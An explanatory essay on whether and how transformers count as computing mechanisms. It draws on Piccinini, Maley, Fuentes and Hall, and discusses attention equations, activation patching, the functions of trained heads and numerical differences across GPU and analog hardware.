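# Computing mechanisms and medium-independent vehicles in explanations of transformers

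## What a computing mechanism is and how a transformer works

The mechanistic account of computation is a philosophical theory of what separates physical systems that compute, such as laptops, from those that do not, such as rocks. In Gualtiero Piccinini's version, the best known, a system computes when it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain variables according to a rule, and when neither the rule nor the variables specify what the system is made of. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, run on digital computers and consist of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations. But researchers who study their inner workings seldom describe them as arithmetic. They describe parts that copy words, move information and write features, and they call the result a mechanism. The mechanistic account offers a way to assess whether they are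 right to do so, even if it seems unnecessary for showing that transformers compute.

### Entities and activities

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a termination condition. Their example is chemical transmission between nerve cells. One neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron. The binding depolarizes the second neuron, making the voltage inside its membrane less negative. The neurons, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing, binding and depolarizing are the activities. The mechanism also depends on how these are organized, since the neurons must be close enough for diffusion to work, the molecule must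 have a shape and charge that fit the receptor, and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right speed.

An activity, in this sense, is what an entity does that brings about a change. Machamer and colleagues insist that a list of entities, properties and successive states cannot replace a description of activities. They point out that penicillin causes recovery from pneumonia only because of what it does. If a diagram shows a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever a scientist cannot name the activity. This standard is demanding for transformers. Anyone with the model can print a complete record of its internal states, down to every number, but on this view the record would still not describe a mechanism.

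Explanations of this kind stop, or "bottom out", at entities and activities that members of the relevant field accept as unproblematic. For molecular biology and neurobiology, Machamer and colleagues list four kinds of basic activity: geometrico-mechanical (fitting, turning, pushing), electro-chemical (bonding, repelling), energetic (such as diffusion) and electro-magnetic (such as conducting impulses along a nerve). They don't include copying a list of numbers, but that is little reason to rule it out as a basic activity in another field, because their claims cover only those two sciences. They also expect the stock of accepted activities to grow, as it did when chemists and researchers studying electricity added new forces to the pushes and pulls of the seventeenth century. They remark that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once someone writes it in a programming language and runs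 it on a machine.

Critics have found the notion of activity too thin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), Stathis Psillos objected that activity-based accounts have nothing deeper to offer about what activities are, and James Woodward objected that they do not explain how causing something relates to being relevant to its explanation. Woodward prefers to define causes through intervention, so that one component is a cause of another if changing the first would be a way of changing the second. The same entry gives a "minimal" definition that many philosophers now share, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organized so that together they are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition does not require regularity, so a mechanism can work only once. Psillos's complaint still applies to it. Without a general test for activities,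 the best available test may be whether a candidate plays the same role in its mechanism that binding and diffusing play in the neuron.

### Two kinds of cause

A cause can matter to an effect without producing it. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations between events, dependence and production. One event depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. Philosophers also call this relation difference-making, since changing the cause would change the effect, whether or not a process connects them. Production is what people mean when they say that one event brings about or generates another, and it requires a connecting process.

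Hall uses a story to separate dependence from production. Suzy is piloting a bomber towards her target, with Billy as her escort. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have destroyed her plane, and the bombing goes ahead. The bombing depends on what Billy did, because it would not have happened if he hadn't pulled the trigger. But nothing travels from Billy's fight to Suzy's plane. Hall calls this pattern double prevention, since Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. Counting it as production would mean accepting action at a distance in an ordinary case.

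One event can also produce another without the second depending on the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a piece of glass and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the glass would have shattered without it because Billy's rock was on its way.

Hall concludes that production and dependence follow different principles. Production runs through unbroken chains of intermediate events, it is transitive, and whether it holds is determined by what happens within the process itself. None of these principles holds for dependence in general, and dependence allows absences to be causes, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. Hall is more confident of the distinction than of any analysis of production, and his own proposal for one is speculative. The distinction matters here because Machamer and colleagues define activities as producers of change,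 so evidence that one thing makes a difference to another is not by itself evidence of an activity.

### Piccinini's definition of computation

Accounts of what it takes for a physical system to compute risk making computation trivial. On the simplest account, a system computes if someone can map its physical states onto the states of a computation so that the transitions match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows how easily a system can meet this condition, using the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. The rock passes through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 onto 0 and the other two onto 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as does a logic gate that repeatedly inverts its own output. Requiring each state to cause the next rules out this mapping, because the sun causes the warming. But under most such restrictions,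 every physical system still performs some computation.

Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) instead defines a physical computing system as a mechanism whose teleological function is to perform physical computations (quoted in Oron Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation*). Such a computation takes place when a functional mechanism manipulates a "medium-independent vehicle according to a rule".

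A functional mechanism is a mechanism with a teleological function, which is something the mechanism is for. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and gives off electrical signals, but only pumping is its function. Jorge Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* (2024), cites a criterion from a later book of Piccinini's, that a function is a causal role whose performance regularly contributes to a goal of organisms, such as survival. Corey Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023), contrasts the heart with the pigment that makes an iris green, which has a cause and a mechanism but no purpose. A mechanism can fail to perform its function, so a computer programmed to calculate f has miscomputed if it malfunctions and returns a wrong number. Under a pure causal mapping, it would count as correctly computing some other mathematical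 function g. Piccinini applies the criterion to artefacts too, so a language model can get its function from the goals of the people who build and use it. It is harder to say what functions the model's parts have, because training shapes them and nobody designs them one by one.

A vehicle is what a computing mechanism manipulates. In a discussion under the post *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini describes it as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change there, and leave. In a pocket calculator, the vehicles are voltages in the circuit. One can identify and track them without assuming anything about what they mean.

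In the 2015 book, which Maley quotes, the rule is "a map from inputs (and possibly internal states) to outputs". The rule only has to specify how outputs ought to relate to inputs, and nothing in the system needs to contain it in written form or consult it. Maley observes that a lawn sprinkler follows a rule in this sense. Given the pressure of the incoming water and the position of the nozzle, water comes out at some pressure and speed. Requiring a rule therefore excludes few systems, and something else must distinguish calculators from sprinklers.

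A vehicle is medium-independent if its definition mentions only degrees of freedom, the separate ways in which a state can vary, and how they are organized. Any physical medium with enough degrees of freedom, organized in the right way, could then carry it. Piccinini contrasts this with a mousetrap, which can be built with a spring, a laser that triggers a falling cage, or a hole under a piece of cloth with cheese in the middle. The mousetrap is multiply realizable, because different kinds of mechanism can achieve the same result. But every mousetrap has to act on mice, and Piccinini says in the comments on *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence* that mice are a specific concrete kind, so a definition that mentions them is not medium-independent. A device that takes two values X and Y and returns X to the power Y, which Fuentes calls an exponentiator, can vary both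 in its mechanism and in the things it works on. Gears, voltages or water levels would all do if they can take enough distinct values.

Shagrir's review identifies which requirement of the mechanistic account of computation excludes which systems. Planets and the weather have no teleological function, cooking and digestion are not medium-independent, and random-number generators follow no rule. Shagrir observes that none of these exclusions depends on the idea of a mechanism, because a stomach is a mechanism too. The mechanistic part of the account instead concerns explanation. Explaining how a system computes means naming its components, what they do and how their organization yields the result. Whether a transformer computes therefore depends on its function, its vehicles and the rule it follows, while explaining how it computes requires identifying its components and their activities.

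*Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) required a computing system to generate output strings from input strings according to a general rule, which excluded analog computers and some neural networks. Under the broader 2015 definition, all neural networks compute, some of them non-digitally. A transformer as a whole meets this definition, at least if the notion of medium independence is sound. Maley argues that it is unsound because it either includes too many things or excludes brains.

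### Computation with and without representation

The definition doesn't require vehicles to be about anything. The content of a representation is what it is about, and having content makes it possible for a representation to be wrong. For example, a map that shows a bridge where there is none misrepresents the river. Piccinini's standard example of computation without content is a computer that sorts meaningless strings of letters into alphabetical order. The strings are its vehicles, and the ordering is its rule. On this account, many computers do manipulate representations, but they don't have to do so to count as computers.

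Semantic accounts hold that representation is essential to computation. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends a version on which laptops, smartphones and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties, and stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not because they lack them. On this view, an investigator must know whether a system's states represent anything before knowing whether they are computational. Piccinini's view allows the investigator to identify the vehicles and the rule first, and then ask whether the vehicles have content.

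In *Physical Computation*, a review of Piccinini's book, Michael Rescorla takes a position between the two. He finds the semantic account implausible as a general theory, but he thinks Piccinini neglects how much representational content often contributes to the explanation. A machine can add numbers only if its states represent numbers, and one cannot explain why anybody built it without mentioning those numbers.

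The distinction between vehicle and content is useful in research on neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Iwan Williams, Ninell Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of its activations, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. The internal item is a vehicle, and the property is its content, if it has any. A researcher can establish that a vehicle exists and affects the output without knowing what, if anything, it represents.

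### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each position. Every later component reads from this vector and adds to it. At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

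Between the start and the end lie the layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer contains attention heads, again twelve, and a feed-forward layer. Write h_i for the residual stream at position i. One head changes it as follows:

h_i ← h_i + Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V h_j

The sum runs over position i itself and all the positions before it. For each position j, the head takes the vector h_j and multiplies it by the matrix W_V, which compresses 768 numbers into 64, and then by W_O, which expands them to 768 again. The number A_ij, the attention weight, determines how strongly position j counts. The weights for a given i are never negative and add up to 1. The head obtains them from two further matrices:

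A_ij = softmax_j [ (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) / √64 ]

W_Q turns the current position's vector into a "query" and W_K turns each candidate's vector into a "key". The dot product of query and key is large when the two match. The softmax function raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, which exaggerates differences. If three positions have scaled scores of 0, 4 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, and the head adds to h_i little besides the transformed vector from the middle position. (Both formulas leave out constant terms and a rescaling of the vectors that most models perform before a component reads them.)

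In these equations, the query-key weights W_Q and W_K determine where a head reads, and the output-value weights W_O and W_V determine what it writes. Replacing the output-value weights would therefore leave that head's attention pattern unchanged. The weights stay the same after training, but the pattern A depends on the vectors in the residual stream, so the same head may read from the previous token in one sentence and from a name ten tokens back in another. Once A is fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors it reads, so doubling h_j in the sum doubles position j's contribution.

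The feed-forward layer works on each position separately:

h_i ← h_i + W_out f(W_in h_i)

W_in expands the vector (to 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small), and each number is the input to one artificial neuron. The function f lets large positive values through and suppresses most negative ones, and W_out maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Since this layer never mixes positions, information about an earlier token can affect the prediction at a later one only by passing through an attention head.

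Each head and feed-forward layer adds a vector to the one at each position, so the final vector there is the sum of the starting vector and all these additions. A component can remove something only by adding its negative. Many researchers believe that features correspond to directions in this vector space, and that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by making their directions almost perpendicular. On this view, a feature write occurs when a component adds a vector along a direction to which later components respond.

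### Patching

To find out which of these additions matter for a given answer, researchers can delete a component's output, which is called ablation, or patch it. Patching replaces an activation with the one from another run and measures how the model's output changes. For example, a researcher runs the model on the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and saves all its activations. She then runs it on "Rome is the capital of", but at one chosen place, such as the output of a single head at the last position, she replaces the activation with the one saved from the Paris run and lets the rest of the computation continue from there.

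The usual measure is the gap between the scores of the two answers. Suppose that "France" leads "Italy" by 3 points on the Paris prompt and trails it by 3 on the Rome prompt. If the patch moves the Rome run to a lead of 1.5 for "France", it has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75 per cent. Some patches are bound to succeed, because overwriting the starting vector of "Rome" with that of "Paris" turns one prompt into the other, and overwriting the last vector before the output replaces the answer. The informative patches are those in between, which show in which layers and through which heads the identity of the city comes to affect the final position.

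A successful patch supports the claim that the output would have been different if this activation had been different. That is difference-making in Hall's sense and causation in Woodward's. It need not be production, and both of Hall's examples have possible counterparts in a transformer. One head might add a vector that stops a second head from lowering the score of "France". Patching the first head would then change the answer, although that head contributed nothing that raises the score, just as Billy contributed nothing to the flight of the bomber. Or a later head might compensate whenever an earlier head's output is missing. Deleting the earlier head would then change almost nothing, even though it produced the answer in the normal run, as Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

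Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can do something that Hall's examples don't allow: isolate the vector that a head added, follow it to the components that read it, and calculate its contribution to the final scores. The resulting trace looks much like a connecting process, though it consists of terms in an equation.

### What the verbs stand for

Williams and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, ultimately seeks what philosophers call mechanistic explanations, which show how a phenomenon arises from organized causal interactions among parts. One reason to seek them is that many different algorithms could give the same answers to the same prompts, so a researcher who knows only the answers does not know how the model reached them. The other is that a researcher who knows which components and activities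 are responsible for a behaviour has a better idea of how to change it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the study of internal mechanisms to bring both a richer understanding of models and more reliable control over them.

If these are mechanistic explanations, they need activities, and the verbs used in interpretability research seem to supply them. Researchers say that a head "copies" a token, "moves" information from one position to another or "writes" a feature into the residual stream. None of these verbs fits the equations exactly. When a head moves information from position j to position i, the information also stays at j. The head copies a compressed and transformed version of h_j, which may be very different from h_j itself. It adds what it writes to what is already in the stream. A sceptic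 could conclude that the equations fully describe what the head does and that the verbs only help people remember them.

Biologists also use verbs loosely. A cell that "transcribes" DNA and "translates" RNA is not literally doing either, and Machamer and colleagues treat such words as short names for many underlying steps, which together may count as an activity in a higher-level mechanism. A sceptic can answer that transcription builds a new molecule, while a head contributes one term to a sum, and the chip that calculates the sum may not handle the heads separately. The equations therefore don't settle whether "copy", "move" and "write" name activities by which parts of a transformer bring about its later states, or are only convenient descriptions of arithmetic. Deciding that requires examining particular heads in particular models.

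## Whether a cylinder lock computes

Corey Maley's main counterexample to the mechanistic account is the cylinder lock, which is found on many front doors. It contains a row of pins that stop the cylinder from turning. The right key opens the lock by lifting each pin to exactly the height at which it no longer blocks the cylinder. The input is the sequence of heights along the key, the internal state is the setting of the pins, and the output is either "locked" or "unlocked". The lock therefore follows a rule that maps one sequence of heights to "unlocked" and every other sequence to "locked".

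The lock also seems to have medium-independent vehicles. According to Piccinini's 2015 book, the rule must be sensitive only to differences along specific dimensions of variation in the vehicle. The lock responds to heights, and the colour, temperature and metal of the key make no difference, as long as the key is rigid and doesn't stick. People make locks to respond to keys in this way, so the lock also has a teleological function.

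Maley argues that Piccinini's account can't exclude locks on the ground that they are for keeping doors shut and not for computing, because the account is meant to explain what computing is. If computing is manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule, and the lock is for doing that, then the lock is for computing. He thinks the same reasoning applies to torque wrenches, pistols, bicycle gears and lawn sprinklers. Piccinini can't simply accept this result, since he holds that a good account of computation must not count the wrong things as computing.

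### The dilemma

The argument about the lock infers medium independence from what a system responds to. Maley calls this order of inference "Rules-First". Neuroscientists have to use it because they can only discover by experiment what rules neurons follow. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued that spike trains, the sequences of electrical pulses neurons send, are medium-independent partly because a silicon circuit could also produce them. Maley objects that this shows only multiple realizability, which corkscrews also have. He offers a simpler argument for their view: the Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe a neuron's firing in terms of voltage, and its other properties don't matter. But engineers can describe the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine, in terms of speeds and angles alone. If the neuron's equations show that it computes, the governor's equations show the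 same, and Piccinini and Bahar deny that the governor computes.

The other order, "MI-First", starts with a rule defined without mentioning anything physical, such as the rule of an abstract machine, and then looks for a system that follows it. Laptops qualify because engineers build them to follow such rules. Nobody defined a brain's rules in advance, though. A neuroscientist could stipulate one, but she wanted the account to help her discover whether the brain computes, and stipulating a rule assumes that it does. So basing medium independence on sensitivity counts too many things as computing, while basing it on a prior definition excludes every natural system.

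Some people would accept that brains don't compute. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a blog post on *The Idealized Mind* (2025), defends the use of computational models to study the brain but questions whether neural systems literally perform computations. Piccinini can't avoid the problem this way, because he wants his account to cover brains. Maley rules out two other ways of avoiding it. The account can't require vehicles to be discrete, because it has to include analog computers. Nor can it require a system to consult an explicit rule, because many computers have their rules wired in.

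In *Two senses of medium independence*, Danielle Williams distinguishes two meanings of the term that help explain the dilemma. In the first, the medium-independent thing is a formal object, such as the game of chess, which people could play with radio-controlled helicopters on city roofs. In the second, it is a description of a physical system that leaves out some of the details. MI-First relies on the first sense and Rules-First on the second. Almost any device can be described with some details left out, which is why Rules-First counts the lock as computing. A successful reply would have to limit which details a description may leave out.

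### Fuentes's higher-order mechanisms

Fuentes proposes such a limit. His example is a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and returns a sum digit and a carry digit. An engineer can build it from transistors or from vacuum tubes, and the different components make the two circuits different physical mechanisms. But a single diagram of logic gates can describe both. In the diagram, one gate outputs the sum, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and another outputs the carry, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

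Fuentes calls each physical circuit a first-order mechanism and the arrangement of gates a higher-order mechanism. The gates are "generalized basic components", parts that researchers describe only by what they do to their inputs and that recur in explanations of a whole class of systems. The basic components of analog computers are integrators, and those of neural networks are neurons with weighted connections. Two systems are the same higher-order mechanism if they have the same generalized components, which perform the same activities and interact in the same way. Critics such as Mazviita Chirimuuta argue that mechanists must treat an explanation without physical detail as a mere sketch. Fuentes answers that the diagram of gates fully explains how the circuit adds. He adds that stating only the input-output function does not fully explain a system, even Piccinini's exponentiator, because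 such a statement leaves out the system's parts.

An abstract description of a system can leave out details, but it must preserve what the system is for. If someone describes a music box only by the mathematical structure of its melodies, the description no longer picks out a device for making sounds.

Fuentes first points out that Piccinini revised the definition in 2020 to require both the mechanism and its vehicles to be multiply realizable. A device that responded to magnetism instead of shape would not be a cylinder lock, so the cylinder lock as such does not qualify. But Fuentes then considers a narrower description, under which the lock's function is to output "open" if and only if someone presents the right pattern. Each pin checks one part of the pattern, and the cylinder turns only if every check succeeds. A magnetic card reader could do the same with different inputs and outputs.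 Fuentes concedes that the lock is a computing mechanism under this description. He still excludes the sprinkler, because its usefulness doesn't depend on exactly how fast it turns.

His reply therefore does not exclude the lock, and his reason for excluding the sprinkler is weak. A farmer might need a sprinkler whose speed follows the water pressure precisely, but that would hardly make it a computer. The requirement to preserve the function is a better reason to exclude it, because a sprinkler has to deliver water and voltages cannot replace the water. Similarly, a torque wrench has to tighten bolts and a pistol has to fire bullets. The lock differs because checking a pattern can be separated from holding a door shut. A keypad and a few lines of code could replace the key and pins, though something solid would still have to block the door. It seems reasonable to describe the lock as a very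 simple computing part with a bolt attached. This adds some unexpected computers, but far fewer than Maley predicted.

A harder case for this reply is the differential gear. In a car, it lets the wheels on either side turn at different speeds, and in mechanical analog computers the same device did arithmetic. A defender of the mechanistic account can say that the gear in the car has to drive the wheels, whereas voltages could replace the rotations in the computer. But the defender still has to explain why the computer gear's function is arithmetic. Maley thinks it is because the rotations represent the values of variables, and he would add to the account a requirement that computing mechanisms process representations.

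### Designed equations and learned circuits

Engineers define a transformer's forward pass, the operations that turn tokens into scores, before any chip runs it. The equations contain vectors and matrices but specify no physical material, so a transformer passes the MI-First test as easily as a calculator does. It would also pass with random weights, so an untrained transformer computes even though its output is gibberish.

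Learned circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task in a trained model, raise the same problem as brains, because no engineer wrote the rule for completing "Paris is the capital of". Researchers have to infer the rule from what the components respond to, which is Rules-First. The inference is safer here than for a neuron or a lock, however, because the states that a learned circuit manipulates are already defined independently of the medium. An attention head operates on vectors whatever its task turns out to be, so researchers only have to discover which vectors matter and what rule connects them.

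They still have to choose between rules. Suppose a head usually gives the preceding token an attention weight of 0.96 and spreads the remaining 0.04 over other tokens. "Copy from the preceding token" describes this behaviour approximately, and the head's equations describe it exactly. Knowing what the head is sensitive to doesn't determine which rule it ought to follow, or whether the 0.04 is an error.

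In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) deny that there is any mystery about how these networks work. They borrow the term "mysterianism" from the philosophy of mind, where it means the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They consider applying this idea to artificial networks inappropriate at best and malicious at worst. They argue that people know the networks' mechanistic structure because people designed and built them, and that people also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They add that unpredictable behaviour is not unique to networks, since experts understand pendulums and databases without being able to predict or control everything these do. In their view, talk of not "understanding" networks helps to sell artificial intelligence.

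*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built, and says that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the problem of interpreting networks with billions of parameters is still unsolved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Re-description Fallacy" to expect that describing a model as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction will settle questions about the causal mechanisms behind its behaviour.

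Much of this dispute comes from assuming that a network has a single mechanism. Dimitri Coelho Mollo explains in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* (2019) that what counts as a mechanism depends partly on the phenomenon it explains. The engineers' equations give the mechanism by which a transformer turns tokens into scores, but not the mechanism by which GPT-2 small continues a particular sentence with "France". All 144 attention heads in that model use the same formula, which doesn't show which heads carry information about the city. Engineers choose the parts of a transformer, but training determines much of what those parts do and how they work together.

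Guest and colleagues could find some support in Fuentes. If explanations of neural networks should refer to neurons and weighted connections, then a complete list of the weights refers to the right kind of thing, and anyone with the model has that list. But the list for GPT-2 small has about 124 million entries and doesn't show what any of them contributes, whereas the diagram of the half-adder explains addition because it shows what each gate contributes. Guest and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who claims that networks are beyond human understanding, but their argument does not establish that anyone already knows how a given network performs a given task, and there would be little reason to run patching experiments if somebody did.

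### What a trained head is for

Choosing between "copy from the preceding token" and the exact equations would be easier if the head had a teleological function, but Coelho Mollo raises a puzzle about whether anything can have the function of computing. On theories like Piccinini's, a part gets its function from its contribution to an organism's goals. On the main rival theories, it gets its function from effects that explain why parts of its kind have persisted. Both the contribution and the effects depend on what the part is made of. A heart, for example, keeps an animal alive because its muscle is strong enough to pump blood. But a computation is the same whatever the part performing it is made of, so it is unclear how a part could acquire the function of performing one.

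He considers two ways of avoiding the puzzle and rejects both. The first is to weaken medium independence. If transforming physical quantities in a regular way were enough, cell membranes and thermometers would compute. If the function instead had to involve one kind of quantity, such as voltages in silicon, a hydraulic machine could never perform the same computation as an electronic one. The second is to drop teleological functions, but then it would be hard to explain how a computer can make mistakes, or why its calculations matter more to what it is than the heat it gives off.

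Coelho Mollo answers that functions to compute do exist. Computer designers begin with a medium-independent blueprint and choose materials that can implement it, so their intentions concern the blueprint. For brains, he relies on functionalism, the view that a system has a mind because of the pattern of causal interactions among its parts, whatever those parts are made of. If functionalism is true, the effects that give a cognitive system its functions depend on that pattern, and any material with the same pattern would have produced the same effects.

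A trained head doesn't quite fit either answer. The designers' intentions give it the function of calculating the attention formula, but not the function of copying the names of cities, which no designer planned.

Piccinini's criterion could supply the missing function. If a head copies the names of cities, if this regularly helps the model to answer correctly, and if people want correct answers, then copying city names is a function of the head. Researchers can test whether the copying helps by deleting the head's output and counting how many answers go wrong. But under this criterion, a head's function also depends on what people want. Suppose that training shaped another head to repeat a writer's spelling mistakes, because writers who misspell a word once tend to do so again. If users want correct spelling, repeating mistakes is not a function of this head, even though training shaped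 it to do that.

Selection by training avoids this problem. On a selected-effects theory, hearts have the function of pumping blood because the pumping done by past hearts explains why there are hearts now. Some philosophers hold that only natural selection can give a biological part its function. Others, including Justin Garson, allow further kinds of selection, and Coelho Mollo mentions trial and error as one way artefacts may get their functions. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, repeatedly changes each weight slightly to reduce the model's prediction error. This differs from natural selection, since no population of heads competes and reproduces. But if the weights of a head came to copy city names because copying them reduced the error, then the copying explains why the head has those weights. That seems close enough to selection for at least the more liberal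 versions of the theory to apply.

This view also solves Coelho Mollo's puzzle for trained heads without appealing to functionalism. Apart from small differences in how chips round numbers, the size of a prediction error depends on the numbers in the model and the text, not on the chip's voltage or temperature. Training therefore favours effects that we can specify without mentioning a medium. Not everything a head does is a function on this view, because some effects may have survived training only because they did no harm.

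### When a head miscomputes

A trained head can have two teleological functions, one from its designers and one from its training, so it can miscompute in two ways.

Suppose that training shaped a head to copy from the preceding token. If a memory fault changes a number and the head's output no longer matches its equations, the head has miscomputed by the designers' standard. Now suppose that the chip works perfectly but, after a long row of blank spaces, the head attends to the first token of the text. Its equations yield exactly this pattern for these inputs, so if it has miscomputed, it has done so only by the standard set by training. A false answer from the model is not enough to show that the head has miscomputed in this second sense. If a text wrongly calls Rome the capital of France and the head correctly copies "Rome", the model may repeat the mistake even though the head performed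 its function.

A researcher could deny that the head ever fails by rewriting its rule as "copy from the preceding token, except after a row of blank spaces". One could also redescribe a worn lock that opens for a neighbour's key as a lock that accepts two keys. The locksmith's specification rules this out, but nobody wrote a specification for what the head learned. The best substitute is evidence about its training. Researchers could run copies of the model saved at different stages of training on training texts that contain rows of blank spaces, force the head to attend to the preceding token in some runs, and compare the prediction errors. If attending to the first token reduced the error, and this is why the behaviour developed, the exception is part of the head's function. If it made no difference or increased the error, while copying from the preceding token reduced it elsewhere, then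 the head miscomputes after blank spaces, even though every multiplication is correct.

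## One transformer on different hardware

If we read the designers' standard strictly, every head on every chip miscomputes, because the standard's equations describe real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and chips keep only a few. The same weights therefore give slightly different results on different hardware, and sometimes very different ones. If the computation is medium-independent, at least some of these differences can't matter, but it is hard to say which.

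### The order of addition

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, represent numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three significant digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, has to be rounded. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order of addition can therefore change the total, using the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. Adding the first two gives 10²⁰, because 0.1 is too small to affect any digit the format keeps, and adding the third gives 0. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, they cancel, and the total is 0.1.

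A transformer adds up long lists of numbers whenever it multiplies a vector by a matrix, and the order depends on how the GPU divides the work. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic split a sum among the GPU's cores differently for small and large batches. The same prompt can therefore get different answers depending on how many other requests share its batch, which users can't know. Many engineers had blamed the varying answers of language models on chance differences in which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab found that the same batch always gives the same result when a model is generating text, so these chance differences play no part.

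The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times. It always took the most probable next token, which removes any deliberate randomness, and still got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the programs so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The change slowed the server, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

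A rounding difference can change the next token only if two candidates have almost the same score, but once one token differs, the texts diverge. The effect is larger in models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines one such model in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Changing the batch size and the number and type of GPUs shifted the model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

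### Weights as conductances

Analog in-memory chips multiply without floating-point numbers. Each weight is stored as the conductance of one or a few tiny devices in a grid. The chip applies an input to each row as a voltage or a pulse, and the current through each device is proportional to the input times the conductance. The currents from all the devices in a column add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. Engineers like this design because it avoids moving weights between memory and processor, which can use more energy than the arithmetic. But every stage introduces errors. The converters round their values and cut off large ones, the devices never take on exactly the intended conductance, and the conductances drift over time.

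In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025) ran a small transformer on a real chip of this kind. The chip held 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million devices. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was only 1.8 per cent below the floating-point version's, though partly because they had fine-tuned the weights to suit the hardware. Drift reduced accuracy by about 5 per cent over 30 days, but recalibration brought the loss down to less than 1 per cent.

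Off-the-shelf language models can do much worse. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on analog arrays one day after programming. Its average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent, which is close to guessing. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent such losses by training models further so that they tolerate analog noise. The table gives average scores in per cent for both approaches. The noise settings differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

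| Model | Digital | Analog, unmodified | Analog, after treatment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74.4 | 27.0 | 72.2 | Rotation (Karfakis and Gupta) |
| Phi-3-mini | 82.1 | 76.5 | 79.7 | Further training (Büchel and colleagues) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.2 | 38.5 | 45.5 | Further training (Büchel and colleagues) |

Further training changes the weights, so the new model computes a somewhat different function from the old one. Karfakis and Gupta keep the function and change only the numbers that the array stores. Suppose that a column pair should output 8 and 0, but the converters cut off everything above 6. Before programming the array, an engineer can mix the two columns' weights so that the array outputs the sum and the difference of the original values, each divided by √2. Both outputs are then about 5.7, which is within range. Repeating the same operation digitally after conversion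 gives back 8 and 0. In general, for a rotation R with transpose Rᵀ,

W x = Rᵀ (R W) x

The array stores R W instead of W, and a digital circuit applies Rᵀ at the end. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the result. On the simulated arrays, rotating the weights this way and treating the inputs similarly raised Phi-4's score from 27.0 to 72.2.

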